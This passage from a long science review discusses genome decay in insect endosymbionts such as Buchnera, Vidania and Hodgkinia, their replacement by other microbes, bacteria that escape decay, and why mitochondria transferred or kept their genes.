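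*Host-specific co-evolution likely driven by diet in Buchnera aphidicola* also reports more than one Buchnera genotype inside individual Russian wheat aphids, which is more variety than biologists expected. Aphids from the United States and South Africa shared 15 of the variable sites, although the two populations had been separated for at least 40 years. Either the variants survived many bottlenecks or the same mutations arose more than once, as happened with ibpA.

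Aphids can adapt too. In *Effect of Host Genotype on Symbiont Titer in the Aphid—Buchnera Symbiosis*, Vogel and Moran (2011) found that pea aphid clones differ in how many Buchnera they carry, partly because they have different numbers of bacteriocytes. If a larger population of Buchnera recovers better from heat, selection on aphids could favour clones that carry more. *Bacterial Symbionts Confer Thermal Tolerance to Cereal Aphids* reports that heat-tolerant individuals of two other aphid species had more bacteria than sensitive ones. This is a correlation, despite the causal claim in the title, and healthier aphids might keep more of their bacteria.

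Optional bacteria can make up for some of Buchnera's weakness. Tougeron and Iltis found that carrying them made almost no difference to aphids at comfortable temperatures (an effect of −0.06 standard deviations) but brought a clear benefit under heat stress (0.65). The benefit came mostly after short heat shocks, and Kucuk and colleagues say it is still unclear whether these bacteria help during long periods of warming.

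Some symbionts make heat harder for their hosts to survive. *Carrying Regiella insecticola Does Not Impose Detectable Life-History Costs*, published in 2026, tested grain aphids from Chile in simulated heat waves. Hamiltonella reduced aphid survival, and more so in the heat, whereas Regiella had little effect.

An optional bacterium can replace Buchnera. *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis* reports that pea aphids without Buchnera survived and reproduced if they carried a particular optional bacterium, which moved into the bacteriocytes. But in aphids that still had Buchnera, the same bacterium suppressed it and slowed the host's growth and reproduction.

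### Symbionts that still move between hosts

Symbionts that move between hosts have more sources of useful variation. In the 2021 review *Genetic innovations in animal–microbe symbioses*, Perreau and Moran classify symbiont populations as closed, open or mixed by how the microbes pass between hosts. They argue that this structure affects which innovations a symbiont can evolve. Buchnera passes only from mother to young, so its population is closed.

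Exchanging partners can help a host species live in different conditions. Leafcutter ants, for example, grow fungi that digest plant material for them, and colonies sometimes acquire fungi from other colonies or even other ant species. Moran reports that populations of Atta texana, a leafcutter ant at the northern edge of the group's range, have fungi suited to their local temperatures, which helps the species live across a large area.

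Many true bugs pick up their essential bacteria, Caballeronia, from the environment in every generation. *Symbiont Gene Expression Predicts Insect Host's Response to High Temperatures* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which leaffooted bugs each received one of six Caballeronia species. Different species gave the best results in cool and warm conditions, and the differences in results became very large above 28 °C. A population of bugs can therefore do well in new conditions if suitable bacteria are already in its surroundings.

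This flexibility carries risks. A young bug that finds no Caballeronia often dies or grows slowly, and some of the bacteria severely harm their hosts in hot weather. An aphid avoids the first risk because it inherits Buchnera from its mother.

The optional bacteria of aphids fall between these two extremes because they usually pass from mother to young but can also spread between families. The protection that Hamiltonella gives against parasitic wasps weakens at moderately high temperatures. Kucuk and colleagues suggested in 2025 that more heat-resistant strains might emerge and spread. In 2026, *Emergent symbiont strains provide thermally robust protection against co-evolved and novel parasitoids* reported new strains in introduced pea aphids that still protect their hosts in the heat. An aphid can gain such protection by acquiring a new strain, whereas improvements to Buchnera normally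 have to arise within its own line.

### Does dependence raise the risk of extinction?

Moran thinks that depending on heat-sensitive bacteria might make a host more likely to go extinct, because the host may occupy a smaller area, and a small range is often the first step towards extinction. Her example is North America's periodical cicadas, some populations of which are shrinking or disappearing. The cicadas depend on two bacteria with very reduced genomes, Sulcia and Hodgkinia, and probably cannot move to new areas. But nobody has shown that heat damage to these bacteria caused the declines.

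Moran contrasts insects like these cicadas with the tiger mosquito, Aedes albopictus, which has no routine inherited bacteria and is spreading north as the climate warms. The mosquito and the cicadas differ in many other ways, including how fast they breed and how easily they travel. Moran acknowledges that there are no systematic data on whether insects with obligate symbionts are generally more sensitive to temperature changes.

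The evidence for a limit on individual hosts is much stronger, at least in pea aphids, where researchers changed the bacteria and measured the result. Testing for a higher extinction risk would require comparing many related insects with and without obligate symbionts under similar changes in climate. The age of many partnerships cannot settle the question, because the lineages that died out are not counted.

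## How far does the decay go, and what slows or ends it?

Planthoppers are sap-feeding insects that arose about 263 million years ago. Their common ancestor carried two bacteria, Sulcia and Vidania, and many of today's planthoppers still inherit both. Biologists can therefore compare what happened to the same two bacteria in dozens of host lineages over the same period. In some lineages the bacteria have changed little, while in others they have lost more than half their genes or disappeared.

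### The smallest bacterial genomes

In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, published in February 2026, Anna Michalik and colleagues analysed DNA from 149 planthopper species in 19 families. They found Vidania in 87 species, usually alongside Sulcia. Species with neither carried fungi instead.

The team compared 131 complete genomes, about half from each bacterium, and worked out which genes the ancestors must have had. The ancestral Sulcia had at least 164 genes with known functions and supplied three of the ten essential amino acids. The ancestral Vidania had at least 169 and supplied the other seven. Since then, neither bacterium appears to have gained a gene in any lineage. Both have lost genes, Vidania far more than Sulcia.

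The two smallest Vidania genomes have 50,141 and 52,460 base pairs. They come from a species of Saccharosydne and from Malenia bosnica, whose ancestors separated about 263 million years ago. The last common ancestor of these two Vidania had a genome about three times as large, so the two genomes must have shrunk independently. Yet they ended up with nearly the same genes in the same order. One has 68 protein-coding genes with known functions and the other has 62.

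Most of the remaining genes help make proteins. Both genomes also keep the whole pathway for one amino acid, phenylalanine, but have lost the other six pathways. Insects use phenylalanine to make tyrosine, which hardens and darkens their outer shell, or cuticle.

Neither genome has any genes for the enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNA, which carries the amino acids to the ribosome. No cell can make proteins without these enzymes. Vidania genomes also have only two to eight genes for copying DNA, compared with more than 30 in E. coli. Michalik and colleagues think the insect supplies the missing proteins, as animal cells do for their mitochondria. They inferred this from the missing genes, the same kind of reasoning that misled biologists about the amoebae. But these bacteria must be getting the proteins from somewhere, and the team found no other bacteria next to them that were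 an obvious source.

### Why some lineages lost so much more

Time alone cannot explain these losses. Every Vidania lineage has had the same 263 million years to decay, but the genomes range from 50 to 137 kilobases. The table shows the five branches of the planthopper family tree on which Vidania lost the most genes.

| Planthopper lineage | Vidania genes lost on the branch | Sulcia | Possible reason |
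|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharosydne | 49 | Lost | Another bacterium, Tokpelaia, makes some amino acids |
| Ancestor of the family Derbidae | 40 | Lost | Young feed on fungi |
| Bebaiotes | 40 | Kept | None identified |
| Meenoplus skotinophilus | 32 | Lost | Lives in caves |
| Ancestor of Cixidia pilatoi | 25 | Lost | Young feed on fungi |

Michalik and colleagues conclude that large losses in such old symbionts mostly follow changes in the host's life rather than a steady, random accumulation of damage. Selection among hosts normally protects the genes that an insect needs. If a new microbe starts to supply the same nutrient, or the insect's diet changes, that protection ends and mutations can destroy them. A host could also take over a function itself, but they could not tell from the data whether this had happened. The other lineages also kept losing genes slowly, mainly those for handling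 genetic information and for general metabolism.

The Vidania in the cave-dwelling insect Meenoplus skotinophilus is the only one in the study that has lost the phenylalanine pathway, though it still makes lysine, another component of cuticle. An insect in a dark, sheltered cave may not need a hard, dark cuticle, which could explain the loss. But the team found no genes in the insect's abdomen to replace those from the nine lost amino acid pathways, and no replacement for many of the genes lost in most of the Derbidae. They could have missed microbes elsewhere in the body.

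Even in Saccharosydne the replacement looks incomplete. Ma, Michalik and colleagues (2025) found in *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* that its Tokpelaia has complete pathways for lysine, histidine and threonine, all of which Vidania once made, but only parts of the pathways for the three amino acids that Sulcia made. Neither Vidania nor Tokpelaia has a complete pathway for three others, methionine, arginine and tryptophan.

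The order of events is also uncertain. A newcomer might have made Vidania's genes unnecessary, or it might have established itself because Vidania was already failing. To tell which happened, biologists would need genomes from many closely related species so that they could date each loss and arrival. The uneven losses rule out a uniform rate of decay, but the evidence for what set off each large loss is circumstantial.

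Michalik and colleagues describe four possible outcomes for a host that depends on a degenerating bacterium. The partnership can settle into a new stable state, the host can stop needing the bacterium, the decay can continue, or another microbe can take over.

### A new stable state

The similarity of the two smallest Vidania genomes suggests that they may be close to a limit. If losses had continued at random, the two bacteria would probably not have kept almost the same genes. Selection may also slow further damage once a genome has little left that the bacterium can do without, as Allen and colleagues proposed for endosymbionts in general.

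Some of the microscope images suggest otherwise, because in several planthoppers with a reduced Vidania and no Sulcia, the cells that house the bacteria showed signs of degeneration. Two genomes, each from a single point in time, also cannot show that the losses have stopped.

The evidence of stability is better in planthoppers whose bacteria have lost less of their genomes. *The Endosymbiont Consortia of Two Cixiidae Planthoppers Reveal an Ancient Symbiosis* (Dittmer, Mahillon and colleagues, 2025) compared the bacteria of two Pentastiridius leporinus, one from France and one from Switzerland, collected about 15 years apart. The Sulcia genomes differed at two of their 157,371 base pairs and the Vidania genomes at 68 of 135,961. Neither bacterium had gained or lost a gene. Fifteen years is a very short time for gene loss, but these bacteria also shared 98 to 100 percent of their gene families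 with their counterparts in planthoppers of another genus, Oliarus.

### When the host stops needing the bacterium

Leafhoppers in the subfamily Typhlocybinae may have lost their symbionts after a change of diet. They feed on the contents of plant cells rather than sap. If that food supplies the amino acids the bacteria once made, a leafhopper can survive without the bacteria, and selection no longer maintains the partnership.

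Michalik and colleagues see a parallel in the planthoppers whose young eat fungi. Some of these insects have lost Sulcia but still have Vidania. A change of diet frees the host only if the bacterium does nothing else the host needs. It would not free aphids, because females without Buchnera produce few or no young even on a complete diet.

### Hodgkinia's continuing decay

Many cicadas inherit Sulcia together with a bacterium called Hodgkinia, which makes histidine, methionine and two vitamins. Hodgkinia's genome is usually smaller than 150 kilobases, and even its genetic code has changed. In most organisms, the codon UGA marks the end of a protein. According to *Unity Makes Strength*, a 2019 review, Hodgkinia reads UGA as the amino acid tryptophan, possibly because it lost the gene for the protein that recognises UGA as a stop signal.

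In some cicadas, a single Hodgkinia lineage has split into several that live in separate cells of the same insect. Each has kept only some of the original genes, according to *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas*. Ordinary gene loss could produce such a split. Some Hodgkinia cells might have a broken copy of one gene while others have a broken copy of another. If the cells can share the genes' products, a cicada with both kinds does as well as before. But its young now have to inherit both kinds, and each kind can keep losing genes that the other still has.

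National Geographic reported that researchers had identified 17 circles of Hodgkinia DNA in periodical cicadas and guessed that the true number was between 20 and 50. At least four of the circles were in different cells.

This arrangement makes some essential genes very scarce. A gene carried by only a small fraction of the cells may yield too little of its product unless those cells use it more. *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* measured DNA and RNA in several cicada species and found no such adjustment. Hodgkinia has lost much of its ability to control how much it uses its genes.

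Inheritance becomes harder too, because a mother has to give every egg all of the lineages. If a lineage makes up a share p of the Hodgkinia cells and an egg receives n cells at random, the chance that the egg misses that lineage is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a lineage makes up 1 percent of the Hodgkinia cells, an egg that receives 100 cells has a 37 percent chance of receiving none of that lineage. With 1,000 cells, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Cicadas seem to pass on more cells when they have more lineages. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* cites counts of about one Hodgkinia cell per Sulcia cell in the eggs of cicadas with a single lineage, 2.4 with six lineages and 11.2 in the species with the most complex mixture. The eggs of cicadas with many lineages have to hold many more bacteria to provide the same nutrients.

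Sulcia lives in the same cicadas but has kept a single, stable genome, so the host's way of life cannot by itself explain why Hodgkinia's genome fragmented. A difference in mutation rate may be part of the explanation, because Sulcia's genes change unusually slowly in the insects where biologists have measured them.

Michalik and colleagues conjecture that such a spiral could eventually drive the host extinct. Most of the Japanese cicada species that biologists examined have lost Hodgkinia altogether and survived.

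### Replacement by a parasite

Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues examined 24 Japanese cicada species in *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (2018). All had Sulcia, but only nine had Hodgkinia. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus, which mothers pass on through their eggs. The cicadas' family tree implies that they lost Hodgkinia at least three times.

On their family tree, the fungi are mixed in with species of Ophiocordyceps, a group of fungi that parasitise cicadas. Parasites had apparently turned into essential partners more than once, and in some cicadas one fungus had later replaced another. The team sequenced the genome of one of these fungi, from the cicada Meimuna opalifera, and found genes for making almost all amino acids and vitamins, more than enough to make up for the loss of Hodgkinia. Unlike most of the others, this fungus also grows in a dish.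 It may have become a symbiont only recently.

Hodgkinia was probably in poor condition before the fungi replaced it. Matsuura and colleagues sequenced DNA from six of the species that still have it, and its genome seemed to be broken into several parts in all six. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can examine the Hodgkinia that the other 15 species lost.

Sulcia can be replaced too, despite its stability. In *Fungal and bacterial endosymbionts of eared leafhoppers of the subfamily Ledrinae* (2016), Nishino, Tanahashi and colleagues describe leafhoppers in which a fungus replaced it.

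Aphids have also replaced Buchnera, though rarely. *Unity Makes Strength* describes two cases, one replacement by a yeast-like fungus and one by the bacterium Skilesia alterna. More often, a second bacterium joins Buchnera. In the aphid subfamily Lachninae, Buchnera lost the ability to make the vitamin riboflavin before the group's last common ancestor. According to *Insect-bacteria parallel evolution in multiple-co-obligate-aphid association*, this loss helped make a second bacterium essential, but Buchnera has stayed and continued to evolve in step with its hosts.

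### The cycle can start again

Replacing the old bacterium gives the host a partner with many working genes, but the new one lives under the same conditions that damaged the old one. If it passes only from mother to young, its populations are small and isolated, and its genome can shrink too.

Tokpelaia is a likely example. Its relatives live in ants, and it has entered planthoppers at least four times. Ma and colleagues found that its genome differs greatly among the four host families.

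| Planthoppers | Tokpelaia genome in kilobases | Essential amino acids it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Bothriocera and Oecleus | 1,960 to 2,210 | Nearly all, though many of the genes look damaged |
| Saccharosydne | about 680 | Three |
| Lyncides | about 630 | None completely |
| Oeclidius | 158 | None |

The Tokpelaia of Oeclidius has only 164 predicted protein-coding genes. Ma and colleagues could identify only two ways it might benefit its host, by helping to make one vitamin and by assembling iron–sulfur clusters, which many proteins contain. It has lost the abilities that make Tokpelaia useful to other planthoppers. The four genomes look like successive stages of decay, but they come from separate partnerships of unknown age, so they do not show how fast the decay happens.

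A host may get much the same nutrients even when some of the bacteria that supply them change. Dittmer and colleagues found that Cixius wagneri and Pentastiridius leporinus both rely on Sulcia and Vidania for essential amino acids but have different third partners. Both third partners supply the amino acid cysteine, but the B vitamins they supply differ slightly.

### What protects some lineages?

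Baumannia kept most of its repair genes and still lost most of its genome, so DNA repair alone is not enough to prevent genome loss. Contact with other bacteria seems to matter more. Even occasional movement between hosts brings different strains together and gives them a chance to recombine.

Clams and mussels can be used to test how transmission affects genome decay, because their symbionts range from those inherited mainly from the mother to those each new host picks up from outside. *Horizontal transmission and recombination maintain forever young bacterial symbiont genomes* found that the route of transmission strongly predicted how often the bacteria recombined. Symbionts passed almost entirely from parent to offspring recombined very rarely, and their genomes were moderately degraded.

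*Diversifying selection and host adaptation in two endosymbiont genomes* (Brownlie, Adamski and colleagues, 2007) compares two strains of Wolbachia, one from fruit flies and one from a parasitic worm. Both seem to have a working set of DNA repair enzymes. In insects, Wolbachia sometimes moves between hosts, and two strains in one insect can recombine. The worm strain passes strictly from mother to offspring and does not share its host with other strains. Its genome is much smaller than those of other Wolbachia.

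This fits the idea that contact between strains protects a genome, but the worm also needs its Wolbachia, while most insects do not need theirs, so the difference in genome size could come from that closer dependence. Insect Wolbachia is also only partly protected, since earlier research found signs of degeneration in it.

### Bacteria inside fungi

A stronger example is Glomeribacter, which lives inside soil fungi that help plants take up minerals. The partnership is at least 400 million years old, much older than the one between Buchnera and aphids. The fungi pass the bacterium on in their spores, but they can live without it, and it occasionally moves from one fungus to another.

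Mondo, Salvioli and colleagues, in *Nondegenerative evolution in ancient heritable bacterial endosymbionts of fungi*, estimated its mutation rate from silent changes, with the formula

μ = dS / 2t

Two groups of Glomeribacter that separated about 220 million years ago (t) differ by 0.894 silent changes per site (dS). Both groups have been changing since they split, so the rate is dS/2t, or about two changes per site per billion years. That is roughly a hundredth of the rate the study cites for Buchnera. Combined with the Glomeribacter rate, the amount of silent variation among Glomeribacter genomes implied an effective population size of about 144 million.

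The corresponding figure for Buchnera is 10 million, which describes variation across a whole population of aphids. Mirchandani and colleagues quote a figure of 10 to 20 because theirs describes only the bacteria that pass from a mother to her young. The large estimates are rough because the formula for population size needs a mutation rate per generation, and Mondo and colleagues used a rate per year.

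The other evidence does not depend on these numbers. The pattern of dN/dS across Glomeribacter's genes resembles that of free-living bacteria, not Buchnera. Its ribosomal RNA shows no loss of stability, and it has almost all of the usual repair genes. There is little sign that harmful mutations are building up, even though Glomeribacter relies on the fungus for part of its metabolism and has lost most of its genome, which is 1.7 megabases compared with 8 to 9 in its free-living relatives.

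The same fungi often carry a second kind of bacterium, related to the mycoplasmas. In *Defying Muller's Ratchet*, Naito and Pawlowska (2016) found that these bacteria are vulnerable to degeneration but proposed that they escape extinction because they can still recombine and rearrange their genomes. In *Molecular evolution patterns reveal life history features of mycoplasma-related endobacteria*, Toomer (2015) had already reported evidence of recombination. The bacteria pass mostly from parent to offspring, but some also seem to spread between hosts.

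Later genomes complicated this account. Longley, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative genomics of Mollicutes-related endobacteria supports a late invasion into Mucoromycota fungi*, found that these bacteria lack many genes for mismatch repair and for homologous recombination, in which matching stretches of DNA pair up. Most still have the genes for XerC and XerD, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA at particular short sequences. The bacteria's family tree also does not match that of the fungi, which suggests that the bacteria entered the fungi several times or spread between them. If so, some of these partnerships may be much younger than Naito and Pawlowska assumed, and those bacteria have had to survive genome decay for less time.

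Two strains from the fungus Linnemannia are exceptions in Longley and colleagues' comparison, with neither XerC nor XerD. One of them has the smallest genome known from a bacterium living in a fungus, at 327 kilobases. We would expect this if recombination had protected the other strains' genomes from shrinking. Longley and colleagues suggest instead that these two strains have lived with their hosts for longer, and both explanations could be true.

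Escape from the ratchet is still a common explanation. The 2026 review *Endosymbiotic interactions in the fungal kingdom*, by Hernandez-Gonzalez, Arechiga-Carvajal and colleagues, describes mobile DNA as a source of recombination in these bacteria and notes that about 5 percent of their genes came from other organisms. By contrast, Sulcia and Vidania show no sign of having gained genes in planthoppers.

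The Chlamydiae, another old group, live inside the cells of animals and other organisms. Köstlbacher, Collingro and colleagues (2021), in *Coevolving Plasmids Drive Gene Flow and Genome Plasticity*, found that plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome, had moved genes among these bacteria over about a billion years. They suggest that this may have limited the effects of Muller's ratchet.

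### Small genomes without decay

Some free-living bacteria also have small genomes, for a different reason. Pelagibacter ubique belongs to the most abundant group of ocean bacteria that feed on organic matter. It has 1,354 protein-coding genes, less than a third as many as E. coli. Martínez-Cano and colleagues report that its genes are typically three DNA letters apart and that biologists found no pseudogenes in its genome.

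The usual explanation is streamlining, in which selection favours cells without unnecessary DNA. DNA contains nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce in much of the ocean, and a small cell has more surface for its volume for absorbing nutrients. The benefit of any one deletion is tiny, so selection can favour it only in an enormous population. Mondo and colleagues cite an effective population size of about 100 billion for the marine bacterium Prochlorococcus. By the rule of thumb for drift, selection in such a population could act on differences in reproduction as small as one part in 100 billion. Among the Buchnera that pass from one aphid to its young, the smallest difference selection can act on is 5 to 10 percent.

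Streamlining, or selection for economy, does not fully explain small genomes. It should also shorten proteins, but the proteins of Prochlorococcus strains with small genomes are about as long as those of their relatives with larger ones. A higher mutation rate after the loss of repair genes could explain the missing genes even if a small genome gave no advantage. Martínez-Cano and colleagues reply that selection may have been strong enough to remove whole genes but too weak to shorten proteins.

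Pelagibacter also depends on other organisms. Researchers could not grow it in an artificial medium until they found the right mix of nutrients, including the amino acids methionine and glycine. It normally gets these from compounds that ocean algae release. But it can take those compounds from the surrounding water, whichever algae they come from, so it does not need a particular host.

Actinomarina minuta, a bacterium known from DNA in Mediterranean seawater, may have only about 800 genes, not many more than the pea aphid's Buchnera. The rice weevil's Sodalis has far more working genes than Actinomarina or Pelagibacter, but it also has many broken ones.

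## Did the ancestors of mitochondria follow the same path?

The bacterial ancestor of mitochondria lost its independence more completely than Buchnera did. It entered another cell at least 1.8 billion years ago, about twelve times as long ago as Buchnera entered aphids. Its descendants now live in nearly all eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms. Mitochondria have kept at most about 70 of the ancestor's protein-coding genes. Many of the others are now in the nucleus, and the cell sends the proteins it makes from them to the mitochondria.

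### The ancestor and what is left of it

The ancestor of mitochondria was related to the alphaproteobacteria, a large group of bacteria that includes *Rickettsia*. Its host was probably related to the Asgard archaea, single-celled organisms without a nucleus. Biologists have not identified the closest living relative of either, partly because mitochondria have so few genes left to compare. *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024) mentions some evidence that the ancestor began as a parasite that took energy from its host.

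The ancestor of mitochondria had around 5,000 genes, according to *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content*. Mitochondria had lost most of these by the time of the last common ancestor of today's eukaryotes. Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, infer that this organism's mitochondria had genes for at least 69 proteins. Its descendants have kept very different numbers of these genes.

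| Organism | Protein-coding genes in its mitochondria |
|---|---|
| Andalucia godoyi, a free-living single-celled organism | about 67 |
| Humans and most other animals | 13 |
| Plasmodium falciparum, a malaria parasite | 3 |
| Chromera velia, a single-celled organism that lives in corals | 2 |
| Giardia, a gut parasite | None, and no mitochondrial DNA |

*MitoCOGs* estimates that mammalian mitochondria need at least 1,500 different proteins, so the 13 protein-coding genes in human mitochondrial DNA encode less than 1 percent of them.

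Butenko and colleagues found that most of the gene losses happened in bursts, often near the origin of a major group, and that mitochondria in many groups have lost few genes in the past billion years. Animals and fungi have nearly the same mitochondrial genes, although their ancestors lost the others separately.

### Lost, moved or replaced

A gene missing from mitochondrial DNA may have been lost without replacement, moved to the nucleus, or replaced by an unrelated gene that does the same job.

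Many genes disappeared early because the host already had genes for the same functions. Others moved to the nucleus. Butenko and colleagues count at least 16 separate moves of atp1, a gene for part of the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy.

Eukaryotes have also replaced some of the ancestor's proteins. Mitochondria need a protein called cytochrome c, which the ancestor finished assembling with a set of bacterial proteins. At least 17 times, eukaryotes have replaced the four mitochondrial genes for this system with a single nuclear gene for an enzyme that does the same work. Nearly all eukaryotes have replaced the ancestor's enzyme for copying DNA into RNA with one that resembles a viral enzyme.

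Some of the genes that moved now serve other parts of the cell. *Unlocking the Complexity of Mitochondrial DNA* reports an estimate that about 800 human genes come from alphaproteobacteria, but that only about 200 of them encode proteins found in mitochondria. Many mitochondrial proteins come from genes the bacterial ancestor never had.

### How a gene moves to the nucleus

A gene transfer starts when a piece of mitochondrial DNA enters the nucleus and becomes part of a chromosome. Such insertions are fairly common, and biologists have detected new ones arising over human generations. The mitochondria still have the gene, because a cell contains many copies of their DNA.

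The nuclear copy usually doesn't work at first. It needs a promoter that the nucleus's machinery recognises, and in some organisms its codons must also change because the mitochondria and the nucleus use slightly different genetic codes. The cell can then make the protein, but outside the mitochondria.

To get back into the mitochondrion, the protein normally needs a targeting signal, a short stretch of amino acids. Protein complexes in the outer and inner membranes recognise the signal and pass the protein through. Butenko and colleagues found that a few proteins still made inside mitochondria already contain sequences resembling such signals, which might make their genes easier to move.

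The cell now has two working copies of the gene and needs only one. If a mutation disables the nuclear copy, the cell still relies on the mitochondrial one, and another transfer can succeed later. If mutations disable the mitochondrial copy and the defective version spreads, the cell needs the nuclear copy. Working genes hardly ever move from the nucleus back to the mitochondria, so even rare transfers add up.

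Biologists disagree about why the transfers spread. Moving a gene to the nucleus may save resources, because a cell has many copies of its mitochondrial DNA but usually only one nuclear genome to maintain. But Butenko and colleagues argue that a new transfer is usually slightly harmful, so it spreads mainly by genetic drift, in small populations whose mitochondria mutate quickly. This could explain why mitochondria lost genes in bursts.

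They also reject the common idea that selection favours a transfer because genes are safer in the nucleus, since a lower mutation rate does not help the individual in which the transfer occurs. Veeraragavan and colleagues agree, but argue that a difference in mutation rates can still favour transfers in a population. If the mitochondrial copy mutates more often, it is more likely to fail than the nuclear copy.

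### Why most insect symbionts are different

Bacteria have machinery for sending proteins out, but it can't simply run in reverse. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* that the ancestors of mitochondria therefore needed new machinery to take in the host's proteins. Once they had it, hundreds of genes could move to the nucleus without the mitochondria losing the proteins those genes encode.

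Nothing similar has happened on a large scale in aphids. No working Buchnera gene has moved into the pea aphid's nucleus, and biologists have confirmed only one aphid protein inside Buchnera. A protein survey found no sign of large-scale import, but it detected only 1,940 of the aphid's 34,616 predicted proteins, so it could have missed some imported proteins.

The difference is not absolute. Sørensen and colleagues describe a weevil whose bacterium, Nardonella, cannot carry out the last step in making tyrosine. Two of the weevil's enzymes appear inside the bacterium and perform that step. Vidania, a bacterium in planthoppers, probably imports host proteins too.

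When a mitochondrial gene moves to the nucleus, the cell keeps the gene's function, whereas if Buchnera loses a gene, the aphid must already have a way to replace its function, find another supplier or do without. The transferred gene also benefits from the nucleus's DNA repair and from recombination when the host reproduces sexually, according to *Cellular and environmental dynamics influence species-specific extents of organelle gene retention*.

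### Why some genes stay

If genes are better protected in the nucleus, it is not obvious why mitochondria still have any. One explanation is that some proteins are hard to import. Many of the remaining genes encode hydrophobic proteins, which repel water and sit inside membranes. A protein of this kind made outside the mitochondrion may not pass through the mitochondrial membranes, or may end up in the wrong part of the cell.

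The main alternative is local control. Mitochondria release energy by passing electrons along a chain of protein complexes, and each mitochondrion needs the right balance of components. A cell can have hundreds of mitochondria. If one is short of a component and has the gene for it, it can make more without changing the supply to the others. Biologists call this idea co-location for redox regulation, or CoRR; redox reactions transfer electrons.

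Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, descend from different bacteria than mitochondria do, but they too have kept genes for parts of an electron transport chain. *Why a chloroplast needs its own genome tethered to the thylakoid membrane* (2025) argues that local control explains this better than the difficulty of importing proteins, since the proteins encoded by chloroplast genes share no structural feature. It predicts that photosynthetic organelles will never lose all their genes. Some organelles that no longer use electron transport have lost all their DNA, which fits the theory. But many electron transport proteins are also hydrophobic, so much of the evidence fits both explanations.

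Johnston and Williams (2016) compared the explanations statistically in *Evolutionary inference across eukaryotes identifies specific pressures favoring mitochondrial gene retention*, using the mitochondrial genomes of 2,015 species. They recorded which of 65 genes were present in each genome. In their model, a genome starts with all 65 genes and loses them one at a time. They estimated which orders of loss best explained the differences between related species, then tested which of ten properties of the genes predicted that order.

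Mitochondrial genes were lost in an order that was far from random. Two properties appeared in 97 to 98 percent of the models best supported by the data: how hydrophobic the gene's protein is, and the gene's share of G and C, the DNA letters that pair more strongly than A and T. A model with only these two properties accounted for about half of the variation in when genes were lost. It is unclear why G and C matter, but Johnston and Williams suggest they make DNA more stable in the mitochondrion's harsh chemical conditions.

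They also found support for local control. In each electron transport complex they examined, the genes mitochondria had kept most often encode the proteins that bind most strongly to the rest of the complex. A mitochondrion that makes these central proteins could control how many complexes it assembles, even if the other proteins come from outside.

Experiments in yeast provided a small independent test of the model. Researchers had tried to move five mitochondrial genes to the nucleus, and the order of difficulty matched the model's predictions. The genes atp8 and rps3 worked there, and cox2 worked after a small change to the protein. The yeast's own atp9 did not work, though a nuclear version from another species did. The attempt to move cob, which almost all mitochondria have kept, failed.

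*Evolutionary inference across eukaryotes identifies universal features shaping organelle gene retention* (Giannakis, Arrowsmith and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to 10,328 genomes from mitochondria and 5,176 from plastids, the organelles that include chloroplasts. A model fitted only to mitochondria predicted how readily plastids kept their genes (correlation 0.55), and one fitted only to plastids did the same for mitochondria (0.65). The same pressures therefore seem to have acted on two organelles with separate origins.

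Neither property of a gene can explain why the same gene stays in the mitochondria in one species and moves to the nucleus in another. Local control may help explain this difference. According to Veeraragavan and colleagues, organisms with high and variable energy demands should benefit more from keeping genes in the mitochondria. Data from many species broadly fit this prediction. Parasites that live inside other organisms have fewer genes in their organelles, while organisms that cannot move away from changing conditions have more. These are correlations across very different organisms, but together with the genetic evidence they suggest that the difficulty of importing proteins and the need for local control both affect which genes stay.

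### Do mitochondria accumulate harmful mutations?

Mitochondrial DNA seems especially vulnerable to Muller's ratchet because in most animals it passes only through the mother and rarely recombines. Gabriel and colleagues describe sexual organisms as carriers of small asexual lineages that they cannot live without.

In 1996 Michael Lynch cited mitochondrial transfer RNAs as evidence of the ratchet. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* reports that the genes for these RNAs change 5 to 50 times as often as comparable nuclear genes. In animals, many of these RNAs have also become shorter and less stable, as have mitochondrial ribosomal RNAs. This resembles the damage that Lambert and Moran found in the ribosomal RNA of insect endosymbionts.

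Mitochondrial genes for proteins are in much better condition than those for RNA. They have changed less than the nuclear genes for parts of the same energy machinery, whereas a simple ratchet would predict the opposite. *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* suggests that mitochondria make so few proteins that selection for accurate protein-making is weak, but that a defect in one of those proteins directly harms the host. The RNA evidence therefore shows that some parts of mitochondria have degenerated, but doesn't show that mitochondria as a whole are failing.

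Evidence of harm also comes from living animals. Howe and Denver (2008), in *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution*, studied wild strains of a small worm. In many strains, some copies of the mitochondrial DNA lacked part of a gene. Strains with a larger share of these copies had fewer offspring. However, some strains had acquired other mutations that should make the deletions less common.

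### How eukaryotes limit the damage

Moving genes to the nucleus is itself a defence against the ratchet, though the genes left behind still need protection. A mitochondrial genome with 13 protein-coding genes has far fewer places for a harmful mutation to occur than one with thousands, which lowers U, the rate of harmful mutations per genome, in Haigh's formula.

Moderately harmful mutations can be more dangerous to a population in the long run than severe ones. In one set of simulations, Gabriel and colleagues modeled populations of eight asexual organisms that acquired an average of 0.01 harmful mutations per individual per generation. The populations lasted about 5,600 generations when each mutation reduced survival by 1 percent, 1,300 when it reduced survival by 10 percent, and 20,800 when it reduced survival by 46 percent. They lasted longest with the most severe mutations because selection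 removed those mutations before they could accumulate. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that imperfect DNA repair could hasten extinction if it turned severe damage into milder mutations.

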